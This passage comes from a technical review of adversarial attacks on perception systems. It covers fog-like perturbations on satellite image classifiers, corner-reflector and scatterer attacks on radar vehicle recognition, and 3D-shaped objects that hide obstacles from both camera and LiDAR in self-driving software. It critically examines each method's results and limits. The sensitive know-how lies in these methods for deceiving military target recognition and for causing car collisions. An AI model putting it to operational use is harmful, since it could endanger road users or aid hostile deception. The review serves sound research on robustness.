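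Training on the same overhead images adds to the resemblance. If every airport in a collection has pale runways on a dark background, any network trained on it can score well by relying on that contrast, and an attack that disturbs the contrast will hurt them all. In the experiments with FogFool and local mixing, the surrogate and target learned from the same training images. An outside attacker would seldom have those images, so success rates against a privately trained classifier could be lower. But Bai and colleagues' attack used only photographs, so similar overhead data cannot be the whole explanation. *GeoThreat* also benefits from a shared origin, since vision-language models typically contain a pretrained image encoder, often CLIP or a similar model.

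Smooth patterns seem to transfer better than fine-grained noise, because networks differ in their sensitivity to fine detail. Liu and colleagues tested this by varying the weight of their smoothness term. On aircraft images, raising the weight from zero to the highest value they tried increased the attack's success rate against Inception-ResNet-v2 from 47% to 75%. The other networks were already easy to fool, and too much smoothing weakened the attack on them.

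FogFool's designers looked for the explanation inside the networks. For each image they recorded how far the attack shifted a network's internal features, then compared the shifts in surrogate and target using a measure called linear centred kernel alignment. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' shifts for each image, after subtracting the average, it equals

$$\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

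where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the shifts match apart from rotation and scale, and a value of 0 means that they are unrelated.

On NWPU, FogFool had the highest average shift similarity of all the attacks, 0.45, and the highest average success rate. Its designers conclude that similar shifts explain why it transfers. The results for individual networks support this explanation less. FogFool's similarity was only 0.21 for AlexNet and 0.11 for VGG-16, yet it fooled both about 75% of the time. A rival attack, SI-NI-FGSM, produced more similar shifts in both networks but fooled them only 29% and 52% of the time. Similar shifts may be part of the reason FogFool transfers, but something else must account for the results on these two networks.

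### What the success rates measure

All these experiments assume that the attacker can alter the image file, as an intruder in an archive or an image supplier might. They do not test printed patterns on the ground.

Even for an intruder, the success rate is a poor measure of harm. If any wrong label counts as a success, labelling an airport as forest counts the same as confusing two similar classes. Many of the errors are between similar classes. Under FogFool, every network tested on UCM mostly misclassified chaparral, a type of shrubland, as forest. That could matter to someone mapping vegetation, but hardly to someone looking for aircraft. Other errors varied by network, with ResNet-50 tending to predict golf courses and DenseNet-201 rivers. Attacks with a chosen target, such as *GeoThreat*, are a better guide to what an attacker could achieve on purpose.

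Small differences between attacks deserve little weight. FogFool's test set for UCM has 420 images, and its average lead over the best rival there is about one percentage point, or four images per network. The lead comes entirely from AlexNet, a 2012 design, on which FogFool scored 44% and the rival 19%. On the other four networks, the rival was ahead by an average of five points. The NWPU result is more convincing because FogFool led on all five unseen networks. However, the paper gives no bound on perturbation size for the rival attacks, so readers can't tell whether the perturbations were equally strong.

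The defence tests have similar limits. The attacked UCM images were either compressed as JPEG files, which discards fine detail, or smoothed. The paper presents FogFool as more resistant to these defences than its rivals, but compression cut its success rate on ResNet-50 from 97% to 30%, close to the strongest rival's 28%. Its advantage was much clearer after smoothing on DenseNet-121, where it still succeeded 68% of the time and its two rivals less than 24%. The tests did not include adversarial training or purification, which tries to remove the perturbation before classification.

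### Whether anyone could make the fog

FogFool's designers call their fog physically plausible. If an attacker could produce it over a real site, write access would be unnecessary and the threat would be far broader. The formulas allow a check. Write the clean image as $x$ and the fog pattern as $C$, both with values from 0 to 1. With the published settings, the attacked image is

$$x' = 0.4\,x + 0.48\,C + 0.12.$$

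The fogged image blends the original scene, at 40% of its contrast, with fog. This can lighten a black pixel by up to 153 brightness steps, while the other attacks allow at most 16.

FogFool's fog is mostly ordinary simulated fog, with a bounded adversarial perturbation on top. The program starts with random, cloud-like noise and adjusts it in twenty steps of at most 1/255 per value. Together these steps can change $C$ by no more than 20/255, which changes the finished image by less than ten brightness levels. The program also blurs the pattern slightly after each step, but blurring cannot make the adjustments larger. The fog makes the perturbation more powerful, because a change of ten brightness levels in a scene with 40% of its contrast has as much effect as a change of about 24 in a clear one.

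The designers also tested the fog without the adjustments. At the same density, most networks kept more than 90% of their normal accuracy. When the adjustments were included and the attacker had full knowledge of the network, the attack succeeded on 97% of UCM images and almost all NWPU images. The small adjustments, which natural fog would lack, therefore cause nearly all the loss of accuracy.

To create FogFool's patterns in real air, the attacker would have to control the fog's density almost pixel by pixel. In a UCM image scaled down for the network, a pixel is about 35 centimetres wide, and the blurring reaches little further than the neighbouring pixels. The fog would have to hold its shape across a 78-metre square while the satellite passed. As the formulas are written, it would also need different patterns in red, green and blue, although the droplets in real fog scatter all visible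 colours about equally. Real fog also hides more of the ground where it is thicker, whereas FogFool's simulated fog varies in brightness but hides the ground equally everywhere.

Timing is also a problem, because the program computes each pattern for a finished image, and the attacker would need the pattern before the satellite took that image. No known method of making fog or smoke offers nearly this much control. The fog resembles weather only to the eye, but that could still help an intruder who edits the file and expects a person to look at it, since haze arouses less suspicion than coloured noise. A suspicious analyst could compare the image with weather records or with neighbouring images from the same pass.

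## Simulated radar experiments on target recognition

Research on fooling radar target recognition also began with edits to finished images. Researchers have since tried to restrict the edits to changes that a real object on the ground could cause. The experiments in this section all ran on computers and differ mainly in how much of the radar's physics they modelled.

### Why a pixel edit may match no scene

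An attacker could in principle darken one pixel of a photograph by painting the matching spot on the ground. This doesn't work for a radar image, because each pixel is a coherent sum of interfering echoes. Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024) therefore object in *SAR-AE-SFP* that attacks copied from optical images alter pixels without any link to a radar signal that could have produced them.

An object's echo also spreads over several pixels, which alone rules out most edits. In the imaging model of *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, the radar records 85 by 85 samples, each with a strength and a phase, for a total of 14,450 numbers. The software then interpolates them into an image of 128 by 128 pixels, which has 16,384 brightness values. Because fewer numbers determine the image than it has brightness values, almost no combination of those values could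 come from any scene an attacker could arrange.

Even if a radar could not produce a particular pixel-edited image, it may be able to produce a similar one, so the edit can still be a clue to where a classifier is weak. But an attack like PGD makes tiny, coordinated changes to thousands of pixels, and the closest image a radar could produce may not preserve them.

### The MSTAR images

Most of these experiments use MSTAR, the vehicle image collection introduced earlier. Two US defence research bodies, DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, developed it in the 1990s. The images come from an airborne X-band radar with a wavelength of about 3 centimetres, and they resolve detail of about 30 centimetres. The ten vehicles include four light armoured vehicles, two tanks, a truck and a bulldozer.

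The collection is old, so it contains no current vehicles or images from current radars. A bigger problem is that the test images closely resemble the training images. In the usual split, 2,747 training images show the vehicles from 17° above the horizon and 2,425 test images show them from 15°. Both sets show the same individual vehicle of each type. Lemeire and colleagues instead divided the images 70/20/10 into training, test and validation sets. The radar took a picture roughly every degree around each vehicle, so many of their test images have a training image from almost the same direction. Their networks labelled 98.8% to 99.7% of the test images correctly, which shows that they can recognise ten particular vehicles again but is much weaker evidence that they can recognise a type of vehicle.

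The background is another problem, because all the MSTAR images of a class show one physical scene. A network can therefore learn to recognise the field instead of the vehicle in it. Peng and colleagues list removing such links between target and background as one aim of research on radar recognition. But the repeated scene also makes MSTAR useful for studying attacks from many directions, and Lemeire and colleagues chose it because other collections lack such repeated views.

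This could make published attacks look stronger or weaker than they are, and it is hard to say which. A reflector attached to the vehicle might have little effect on a network that relied heavily on the field, while a network that had learned only superficial features of ten vehicles might be unusually easy to confuse. Either way, a success rate on MSTAR applies to networks that have learned this collection, including its incidental patterns.

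The vehicles also differ in what networks mistake them for. Attacks on the bulldozer mostly make networks classify it as a truck, an anti-aircraft vehicle or one of the tanks, whichever attack or network the researchers use. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* found that networks mistook each vehicle mainly for two to five others. Similar networks trained on the same images are likely to share these confusions, which may help attacks transfer between them. The pattern also makes some successful attacks less useful to the attacker, because the experiments count mistaking one tank for another as a success even though this would hardly protect the tank.

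### From pixel edits to added scatterers

The first attacks treated a radar image as a greyscale photograph. Lemeire and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Chen and others in which pixel attacks on radar images had higher fooling rates, and transferred better, than those on optical images. Later attacks changed only the part of the image that shows the vehicle. According to Cui and colleagues, altering a quarter of the image or less was enough.

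Another group of attacks warps the image, shifting values along a smooth pattern of small displacements instead of adding brightness. Cui and colleagues describe a version that warps the radar's complex data before the software reduces them to brightness. They consider it better suited to radar data and report that it transfers better, but it still requires access to the radar's processing. To get the same result from the ground, an attacker would have to move the vehicle's scattering centres, in effect reshaping the vehicle.

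*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* introduced the scattering model guided adversarial attack (SMGAA) in 2022, which draws more directly on the physics of radar. The attacker chooses a few artificial scattering centres instead of pixels. Seven numbers describe each centre: its strength, its two position coordinates, its length, its orientation, and how its echo varies with frequency and with angle. An attack with three scatterers therefore has only 21 numbers to choose. A standard model of radar scattering turns these numbers into an image, which the program adds to the picture of the vehicle.

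Because the program can calculate how each number affects the classifier's loss, it can adjust them step by step, much as PGD adjusts pixels. The search easily gets stuck, so it runs from 100 random starting points at once and sometimes accepts a step that weakens the attack. In tests on 1,000 images that all eight networks had classified correctly, one scatterer fooled the networks 53.7% of the time on average, two 77.1% and three 87.2%. With three scatterers, the rate ranged from 74.8% on MobileNetV2 to 93.0% on AlexNet.

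These are white-box results, and SMGAA computes new scatterers for every image, so the attacker must know the network, the viewing angle and the exact image the radar will take. The average success rate of three-scatterer attacks dropped to 25.7% on networks other than the one used to design them.

The paper also compares SMGAA with pixel attacks after filtering. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, cut PGD's success rate from 42.4% to 3.1%, but a single scatterer's only from 53.7% to 40.1%. The comparison favours the scatterers because of how the researchers equalised the attacks. They gave PGD the scatterer's average change per pixel, which was less than one brightness step of an 8-bit image. A scatterer concentrates its change in a few dozen pixels, while PGD spread its change thinly across the whole picture, where a filter easily removes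 it. One pixel attack that makes smoother changes, the speckle-variant attack, still succeeded 69.2% of the time after the same filter, so surviving a filter isn't evidence that an attack is physically possible.

### How physical the scatterers are

SMGAA's scatterers obey a scattering model, but the way it combines them with the vehicle is less realistic. It adds the brightness of the scatterer's image to the brightness of the original. The paper justifies this by noting that radar processing is linear, so adding images is equivalent to adding signals. That holds for complex images, which still contain phases. For brightness alone, it holds only if the two echoes arrive in step:

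$$|u + v| \le |u| + |v|,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the complex echoes in one pixel. In the earlier example of a ground echo of 3 and an object's echo of 2, the real pixel could take any value from 1 to 5. SMGAA would always make it 5. Its scatterers can brighten a pixel but never darken one, although real ones could do either.

The fooling rate also depends on the type of scatterer. SMGAA can use four compact types and four extended ones. Extended scatterers, such as long edges and cylinders, change more pixels and did much better, with an average fooling rate of 57.5% in a smaller test. The three-sided corner reflector that most later studies assume is a compact type, so we can't infer its fooling rate from SMGAA's headline figures.

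In another respect, SMGAA restricts the attacker too much. Its main experiments forbid any scatterer brighter than the vehicle's brightest point, a limit that a real reflector could easily exceed. Radar software often scales an image by its brightest point, so a stronger scatterer would make everything else look dimmer. In a test with one scatterer and 100 images, raising the limit by 1.5 decibels, about a fifth in amplitude, increased the average fooling rate from 45.6% to 79.3%.

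SMGAA begins its search on the vehicle or in its radar shadow, the dark area behind the vehicle that the pulses do not reach. Starting there gave a fooling rate of 45.6%, compared with 20.9% for starting in the background, and the most vulnerable places lay largely in the shadow. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* raises the more basic objection that an object in the shadow receives hardly any of the radar's signal, so it cannot return a strong echo. It adds that the shadow moves whenever the radar's viewing direction changes.

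Its own attack, the on-target scatterer attack (OTSA), keeps the scatterers on the vehicle. It maximises the classifier's loss plus a reward for staying there:

$$L(\theta, x + I(a), y) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} S(p_i),$$

where $I(a)$ is the image of the $K$ added scatterers, $p_i$ is the position of scatterer $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reward. The reward $S$ is constant across the vehicle and falls away outside it. A scatterer can therefore move freely over the vehicle, but the search pulls it back if it strays.

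In tests on nine classifiers with 100 MSTAR images, OTSA succeeded much more often than SMGAA. However, all scatterers that lay off the vehicle were deleted before scoring. SMGAA does not require scatterers to lie on the vehicle, so this was bound to lower its success rate. The test shows how much SMGAA depends on scatterers in impossible positions, but is weaker evidence that OTSA would work in the field. OTSA also assumes a stationary vehicle and a known viewing direction, and uses a two-dimensional scattering model.

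### Changing the vehicle's own echo

An attacker could also change how strongly the vehicle's surfaces reflect, instead of changing its surroundings. Cui and colleagues start from a three-dimensional computer model of the vehicle, with a surface of thousands of small facets. The program RaySAR traces the radar's rays as they bounce off the facets and computes the resulting image. The attack changes each facet's mirror-like reflection and diffuse scattering, moving both closer to those of the surrounding ground.

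RaySAR provides no gradient, so the attack estimates one by slightly changing a group of facets, rendering new images and checking whether the classifier's loss has risen. It uses the average loss over many images to look for one set of surface properties that works from many directions. This improves on choosing new scatterers for each image.

The attack's effect varied greatly by vehicle. Cui and colleagues rendered each vehicle from 36 directions and tested a network that had labelled every image correctly before the attack. Its accuracy fell to zero for one scout car and to 16.7% for the T-72 tank, but only to 80.6% for an anti-aircraft vehicle. The attack failed completely on the BTR-60, an armoured carrier. The researchers suspect that the BTR-60 looks too different from the other vehicles in the set to be confused with them.

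The success rate also depended on the viewing direction. When they viewed the altered T-72 from all 360 degrees, the average success rate over ten networks was 84% in the best 60-degree sector and 48% in the worst. They suggest that the camera's position in the simulation caused the difference, but they did not test this.

Ordinary radar camouflage also makes a vehicle reflect like the ground, so it is unclear how much of the effect is adversarial. Random changes to the surface hardly affected the network, so the choice of facets seems to matter. But the paper doesn't compare random and optimised changes that dim the vehicle equally, so its results can't separate the effect of dimming from that of the choice of facets.

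Cui and colleagues call their examples "real physics" and those of SMGAA and OTSA "pseudo physics". The first label is overstated, because Cui and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers only on simulated images, and RaySAR approximates radar echoes with formulas for the reflection of light. They also did not identify any material with the required properties, and their examples would need thousands of patches of it. Lemeire and colleagues note that the material data RaySAR needs are scarcely available.

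### When the attacker has only simulated images

The opposite mismatch arises when an attacker designs an attack on simulated images and the victim's network was trained on real ones. Peng and colleagues studied this with SAMPLE, a collection of 1,345 measured vehicle images, each paired with a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same direction. The drop in success reported earlier occurred with all six attacks they tried. Each lost more than 40% of its success when they trained the surrogate on simulated images instead of measured ones, and plain PGD's success rate fell from 52% to 25%.

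Their explanation is that the surrogate's gradient points in the wrong direction. They measure the agreement between two gradients $g$ and $h$ by

$$\cos(g, h) = \frac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|\,\|h\|},$$

which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. For most pairs of simulated and measured images, the surrogate and the target agreed slightly. An attacker can't calculate this number, because it requires the target network and the measured image.

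Peng and colleagues therefore add random noise to each simulated image and use the noisy copy as a substitute for a measurement. They then retrain the surrogate so that its gradients on the clean and noisy copies agree, and adjust its structure while keeping its gradients similar to those of the original surrogate. Their reasoning is that a surrogate whose gradient changes little under arbitrary noise is also more likely to work despite the differences between simulation and reality.

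In the main version of the experiment, the attacker has a simulated image from exactly the right direction. SAMPLE also covers only 70 degrees of compass direction, and an attacker who had to plan for all 360 degrees would face a harder problem.

### SAIPAS and the unknown viewing angle

Lemeire and colleagues address that problem with SAIPAS, an attack in which the attacker places corner reflectors on or near a vehicle without knowing where the radar will be. The attacker knows the classifier and the radar's technical specifications, and aims to make the classifier assign any wrong label.

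SAIPAS adapts the earlier formula for an attacker with scene access. It replaces the average over all viewing conditions $\varphi$ with an average over $N$ known views, and splits the altered image into two parts:

$$\max_{a} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(\theta,\; G_{\varphi_n}(s) + G_{\varphi_n}(a),\; y\big).$$

The first part, $G_{\varphi_n}(s)$, is a real MSTAR image of the unaltered scene from direction $\varphi_n$. The second, $G_{\varphi_n}(a)$, is a simulated image of the reflectors alone from the same direction. Superposing the two avoids simulating the vehicle, which is much more complicated than a few metal plates. This relies on the approximation that separate scatterers contribute independently to the total echo.

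For each reflector and view, the program first calculates the echo. A pulse can bounce off one, two or all three of the reflector's plates in different orders, so the program adds up the contributions of three single-bounce, six double-bounce and six triple-bounce paths. It then follows the steps of a real radar: it simulates the pulses sent along a straight flight path, delays and combines the echoes, removes the carrier wave, and focuses the result into an image.

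It is also difficult to keep a reflector in the same place on the vehicle from one view to the next, because the vehicles are not perfectly centred in the MSTAR images. Lemeire and colleagues rotated all the images of a vehicle into a common orientation and averaged them to estimate its outline, then fitted that outline to each image. MSTAR does not include the true outlines, so they could check the fit only by eye.

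A reflector returns a strong echo over about a quarter of a circle. Four reflectors facing different ways can therefore cover every compass direction, with one echo fading as the next appears. The program searches for the best arrangement on images spaced about 10 degrees apart, and the researchers test that arrangement on the remaining images. They calculate the fooling rate on the images the network classified correctly before the attack, then average it over the ten vehicles. The table gives the results for AConvNet, a small network designed for radar images.

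| Reflectors | What the attacker knows and chooses | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four | Direction unknown; positions and orientations optimised | 69.1% |
| Four | Direction unknown; only positions optimised | 59.8% |
| Four | Direction unknown; random arrangement | 7.4% |
| Three | Direction unknown; positions and orientations optimised | 40.7% |
| Eight | Direction unknown; positions and orientations optimised | 82.2% |
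| Four | As in the first row, but planned on views 90° apart | 37.0% |
| One | Direction known to within 45°; position optimised | 47.3% |
| One | Direction known exactly; position optimised | Up to 99.2% |

Three reflectors leave a quarter of the circle uncovered. If lost coverage were the only difference, the fooling rate would fall from 69.1% with four reflectors to about 52% with three. It fell to 40.7%, so something else also made the arrangement worse. Eight reflectors may do better than four because at least two are in view from every direction, but Lemeire and colleagues point out that eight take more work to install and are more conspicuous.

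The gap between fooling rates of 69.1% and 7.4% is the paper's main evidence that SAIPAS exploits weaknesses in the network and does more than clutter the image with bright spots. But the random arrangement is a poor comparison. It keeps the reflectors facing four different ways but draws their positions and tilts at random. By the paper's formulas, if the tilts came from the full range the optimiser may use, about four in ten reflectors would return no significant echo at the two viewing heights that supply most of the images. Many of the rest could land on open ground. A fairer test would place all the reflectors on the vehicle, tilt them sensibly and randomise only their exact positions. Its fooling rate would probably be higher than 7.4%, but how much higher is unknown.

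The 69.1% rate is also not an upper limit, because a better search method might fool the network more often. Four search methods, each given the same number of attempts, produced average rates from 35.0% to 63.6%, and tuning the best one raised the rate to 69.1%. Letting each reflector face any direction lowered the rate to 47.3%, even though this wider search includes every arrangement available to the narrower one. Its best arrangement must therefore do at least as well during planning, but the search failed to find it.

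SAIPAS aims to work from any direction above the horizon, but the MSTAR images test this well only for compass direction, and much less for elevation angle. For seven of the ten vehicles, the images come from only two elevation angles, 15° and 17°. The other three vehicles also have images from 30° and 45°.

#### Unknown networks and partly known directions

To test transfer, Lemeire and colleagues designed reflector arrangements on each of five networks and tried them on the others. Arrangements designed on AConvNet transferred well, fooling AlexNet 76.9% of the time, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Those designed on the other networks were generally less effective on networks they had not been designed on. MobileNetV2 was the hardest target for every surrogate, as it had been for SMGAA.

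This is a black-box test only in a limited sense, because the researchers trained all five networks on MSTAR. The attacker also plans the arrangement of reflectors using measured images of the same vehicle in the same scene. An army could perhaps obtain such images by flying a radar over its own vehicles, but that radar would have to match the opponent's. If the army had to rely on simulated images, Peng and colleagues' results suggest that the attack could be much weaker. Their attacks changed pixels, however, so an attack with reflectors may weaken by a different amount.

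An attacker who can predict the radar's direction to within 45 degrees needs fewer reflectors, because one can cover that whole range. Its fooling rate of 47.3% is lower than that of four reflectors in an unknown direction, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. The program planned the single reflector on one image with fewer search steps, and the four on dozens of images.

The 99.2% for an exactly known direction comes from testing each reflector on the same image the program used to place it. Lemeire and colleagues include this figure because earlier reflector studies made the same assumption. It shows how easy the attack becomes when the attacker can prepare for a single known image. Lemeire and colleagues decline to compare their other figures directly with those studies, because each study allows different changes to the scene and an attack can reach a high fooling rate by giving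 up realism.

### What the simulations leave out

The most important missing measurement may be the reflector's brightness. MSTAR stores brightness on a relative scale, so the images alone aren't enough to calculate how bright a given reflector would look beside a given vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues therefore had to choose a value, and they set the peak of a reflector facing the radar to half the average brightness of the vehicles' strongest points. A real reflector might be much brighter or dimmer, and SMGAA's results show that even small differences in brightness can change the fooling rate considerably.

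SAIPAS also doesn't model the vehicle blocking a reflector, and its search can place a reflector behind the hull as seen from the directions it is supposed to cover. Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may therefore overestimate coverage. Because the simulation superimposes the reflectors' echoes on the original ones, it also keeps echoes from objects that a real reflector would hide.

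The simulation also describes a reflector's position with two coordinates and no height. In a radar image, a raised object appears closer to the sensor than it is. With the radar 15° above the horizon, a reflector two metres up on a vehicle would appear shifted by about half a metre, and at 45° by two metres. An arrangement of reflectors that looks right in the simulation could therefore produce bright spots in the wrong places.

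Multipath adds echoes that neither the vehicle nor the reflector would produce alone. A pulse can bounce from the hull into a reflector, or from the ground to the hull and back, and each detour delays the echo. SAIPAS models bounces between the reflector's own plates but leaves out those between the reflector and the vehicle. These extra echoes could strengthen, weaken or move the bright spots the attack depends on.

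The MSTAR images include ground clutter, the weak echoes from soil and plants, only as it was on the day of the flight. An arrangement planned with those images might work less well on wet ground or beside trees. Superposition is also exact only while both images retain their phases, and the formulas for SAIPAS do not specify whether the images are added before or after the software discards the phases. If they are added after, the simulation ignores interference and has the same weakness as SMGAA. If they are added before, a shift of a few millimetres could change the result wherever the reflector's echo overlaps a strong echo from the vehicle.

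Lemeire and colleagues assume perfect placement and did not measure how quickly the fooling rate falls with placement errors. The SMGAA experiments partly fill this gap. Their scatterers still worked after small changes in position, strength and length, but only within a fairly narrow range, and errors in distance from the radar did more harm than sideways ones. Even a perfect arrangement would need readjustment if the vehicle moved relative to its surroundings or the reflectors shifted. Because the search ignores the vehicle's shape, some reflectors might also block a hatch, a moving part or the crew's own sensors.

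The simulations also begin with an image already cropped around the vehicle. In a complete system, other software must first find the vehicle in a larger scene, and strong bright spots could make that easier. An attacker might then make the classifier mislabel the vehicle but also reveal it to a system that would otherwise have missed it. Whether the attacker benefits depends on how the operator responds to the mislabelled vehicle.

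The simulated aircraft flies in a straight line, 4.5 to 5 kilometres from the vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues did not simulate a satellite, although the growing number of radar satellites partly motivated their work. Their method could be used with a different radar if somebody modelled it, but the fooling rates might change.

A flight with real reflectors would include all these effects at once. In 2022, SMGAA's designers announced plans for real-world tests. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Lemeire and colleagues still report that "no validated end-to-end physical flight implementations exist in the literature". The closest their own work comes to a physical check is its reflector model, which they built on a 1995 method whose predictions had agreed closely with measurements. Those measurements support the calculated echo of a reflector standing alone, but they don't show how a classifier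 would respond to one beside a vehicle. In a flight test, the attack could fool the classifier less often than in simulation if the hull blocked some reflectors, or more often if the reflectors were brighter than the simulation assumes.

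## Experiments with one object that misleads several vehicle sensors

People who use sensor fusion as a defence assume that an attacker cannot corrupt every sensor at once. Cao and colleagues tested that assumption in 2021 with MSF-ADV (MSF stands for multi-sensor fusion), a method for designing a solid object that both the camera and lidar networks fail to detect.

### Independent failures and shared causes

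Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss an obstacle 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01.$$

If two sensors each miss 10% of obstacles, and their misses are independent, a car that brakes for anything either sensor reports will miss 1% of obstacles. But when a shared cause makes both sensors always miss the same obstacles, the car will miss 10%, as it would with one sensor.

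An adversarial object also raises each sensor's miss rate. If each sensor misses the object 95% of the time, both miss it about 90% of the time, even if their misses are independent. The miss rates measured in ordinary driving would still be 10% for each sensor and 1% for both, because ordinary obstacles don't have the shape that makes both networks fail.

### How MSF-ADV finds a shape

An object's shape affects both lidar and camera data. A dent in a traffic cone, for example, moves the points where laser pulses land and changes the outline and shading in the camera image. MSF-ADV starts with a mesh of an ordinary object, made of small flat faces, and moves the corners of those faces, called vertices. Cao and colleagues did not change the colours because odd colours attract attention and are hard to print accurately.

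MSF-ADV chooses the direction of each move by calculating how it would affect the two networks' confidence that an object is there. Printing a new object and driving a car past it after every step would be impractical, so MSF-ADV simulates both sensors with differentiable renderers, which calculate a sensor's output and how that output would change if a vertex moved slightly. The LiDAR renderer follows each laser ray to the place where it meets the mesh, and the camera renderer draws the mesh into a recorded image of the road. Both use the same mesh and the measured positions of the two sensors, so the image and the point cloud show the same object in the same place.

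Write $M$ for the normal mesh and $M'$ for the altered one. MSF-ADV looks for

$$\min_{M'} \; \mathbb{E}_t\big[\,C(t(M')) + \lambda\, R(M', M)\,\big] \qquad \text{with } \|M' - M\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $C$ is the sum of the two networks' detection confidences and $t$ is a random change in the object's position and angle. The term $R$ favours smooth surfaces that a 3D printer can make, $\lambda$ sets its weight, and $\varepsilon$ limits how far a vertex may move in each direction. PGD does the minimising.

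One step in the LiDAR software blocks the gradient. To save time, the software divides space into cells and passes the network a summary of each cell, such as the number of points in it or their average height. Each point counts as 1 if it is inside a given cell and 0 if it is outside. Moving the point slightly usually leaves this value unchanged, and at the cell's boundary the value jumps, so the gradient doesn't show which way to move the point.

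MSF-ADV replaces this hard rule with a gradual one during the search. For a cell one unit wide, centred at $u_m$, the degree to which a point at $u$ belongs to the cell along one axis is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\mu\big(|u - u_m| - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big),$$

and the program multiplies the values for the three axes. The number $\mu$ sets how steeply the value falls at the boundary. Ordinary linear interpolation would also give a gradient, but a less accurate summary. A point 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 units from the cell's centre along the three axes lies inside the cell, yet interpolation gives it a membership of only $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.504$. The steeper function gives almost exactly 1.

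The attack's success depends heavily on $\mu$. In a test on 20 scenes, the attack always succeeded with the chosen value, but only 75% of the time with a value ten times smaller and 60% with one ten times larger. A small $\mu$ probably misrepresents what the network receives, while a large one brings back the jump that blocked the gradient.

### Results in recordings, on a real road and in a simulator

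Cao and colleagues attacked networks from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and YOLOv3, a general-purpose camera detector that the open-source system Autoware used. They combined two LiDAR networks with two camera networks to make four pairs. The road scenes came from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings.

| Test | What was real | Altered object | Normal object |
|---|---|---|---|
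| 100 recorded scenes per object type | The road data | Both networks missed it in 91% to 100% of scenes | Detected in every scene |
| Transfer to another pair of networks | The road data | About 75% success on average | Detected in every scene |
| Printed cube on a road | Object, road and LiDAR, but no camera | LiDAR network missed it in 107 of 108 frames | Missed in 15 of 99 frames |
| Miniature road | Small printed cone, camera and LiDAR | Both networks missed it at 17 or 18 of 20 positions | Missed at 4 or 1 of 20 positions |
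| Apollo in a driving simulator | The driving software | Collision in 100 of 100 runs | No collisions in 100 runs |

The recorded scenes contained a rendered traffic cone, bench or toy car. An attack counted as a success only if both networks missed the object, which happened in every scene for the cone and the bench and in 91% of scenes for the toy car. This is a strict standard for late fusion, because no rule can restore an object that neither network reports. However, the experiment did not test the fusion step, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tried systems in which a network does the fusing.

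The program achieved these success rates by optimising a new object for each scene with full knowledge of both networks. This optimisation was necessary, since random dents of similar size fooled both networks only 8% of the time.

The dents were also about as deep as the limit allowed. Vertices could move up to 2 centimetres along each axis, or at most $2\sqrt{3} \approx 3.46$ centimetres in total, and the average movement was between 3.25 and 3.46 centimetres. When the limit was reduced to half a centimetre, the success rate for the cone fell from 100% to 76%. The rate may be even lower with a real sensor, because half a centimetre of depth changes an echo's arrival time by only about 33 trillionths of a second.

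The 75% transfer figure needs similar caution. Four pairs of networks give twelve ways to design an object on one pair and test it on another. In eight of those, the two pairs share a network, so only one of the tested networks had not been used to design the object. The success rate may well be lower when both networks are new.

#### The printed objects

The road test with the cube comes closest to real driving, but it covered only LiDAR because the researchers lost access to the test car early in the project, before they could try a camera. The LiDAR network came from an older version of Apollo and missed the normal cube in 15% of frames. It missed the adversarial cube in 99%, a difference too large to blame on a weak detector.

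For the joint test, Cao and colleagues printed a cone at less than a sixth of full size, placed it on a paper road, and scaled up the LiDAR measurements. The newer Apollo networks both missed it at 18 of 20 positions. With so few trials, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. All the positions correspond to a cone 3 to 3.5 metres in front of a full-sized car. By their figures, a car travelling at 40 km/h needs 7 metres to brake, so it would already have had to start braking. Their evidence for longer distances comes from rendered scenes, where the attack's average success rate stayed above 95% between 5 and 35 metres.

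The simulator runs provided the missing evidence that these perception failures can cause a crash. Apollo approached a cone at 30 km/h on a single-lane road and, according to its logs, both networks missed the altered cone in every frame. The 100 runs differed only slightly in the car's path and message timing. They show that the crash is repeatable in this one situation, but they are much weaker evidence about other roads, speeds and objects.

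A person might still notice the altered cone. In an online survey of 105 drivers, about 60% accepted it as a valid traffic cone, and about the same share accepted the normal one. The drivers judged rendered pictures, so the similar results may partly reflect how artificial both cones looked.

### Defences tried against MSF-ADV

Cao and colleagues first tried to clean the sensor data without retraining any network. Median smoothing of both the image and the point cloud worked best, cutting the attack's success rate on the cone from 100% to 66% without making the networks miss normal cones. JPEG compression, coarser number formats and an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds the image) were less effective. Under heavy processing, the attack's apparent success rate rose again only because the networks also missed normal cones.

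The researchers also retrained YOLOv3 with adversarial objects mixed into its training data, which cut the success rate for the bench to 69%. Adversarial training, which updates the attack as the network learns, reduced it only to 95%, probably because two attack steps per update were too few to produce strong examples. The researchers limited the number of steps because each one requires rendering the object for two sensors, which takes a lot of computation. They could not retrain Apollo's networks because Baidu had not released the training data.

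None of these tests used an adaptive attack, so the 66% and 69% figures are probably too favourable to the defender. The paper also suggests adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs at different positions, but tests neither.

### An object on a vehicle's roof

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked a system that Cao and colleagues had left out, a detector that uses mid-level fusion. It projects image features into three-dimensional space to merge them with the LiDAR features.

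The attack places an object on the roof of another vehicle to hide that vehicle, and changes both the object's shape and its colours. A single universal object has to work on every vehicle in a collection, so the attacker needs no recording of the particular road. However, the object can be up to 1.6 metres long and wide and a metre high, which other drivers would notice. All the tests were simulated, without shadows, transparent parts or reflective materials.

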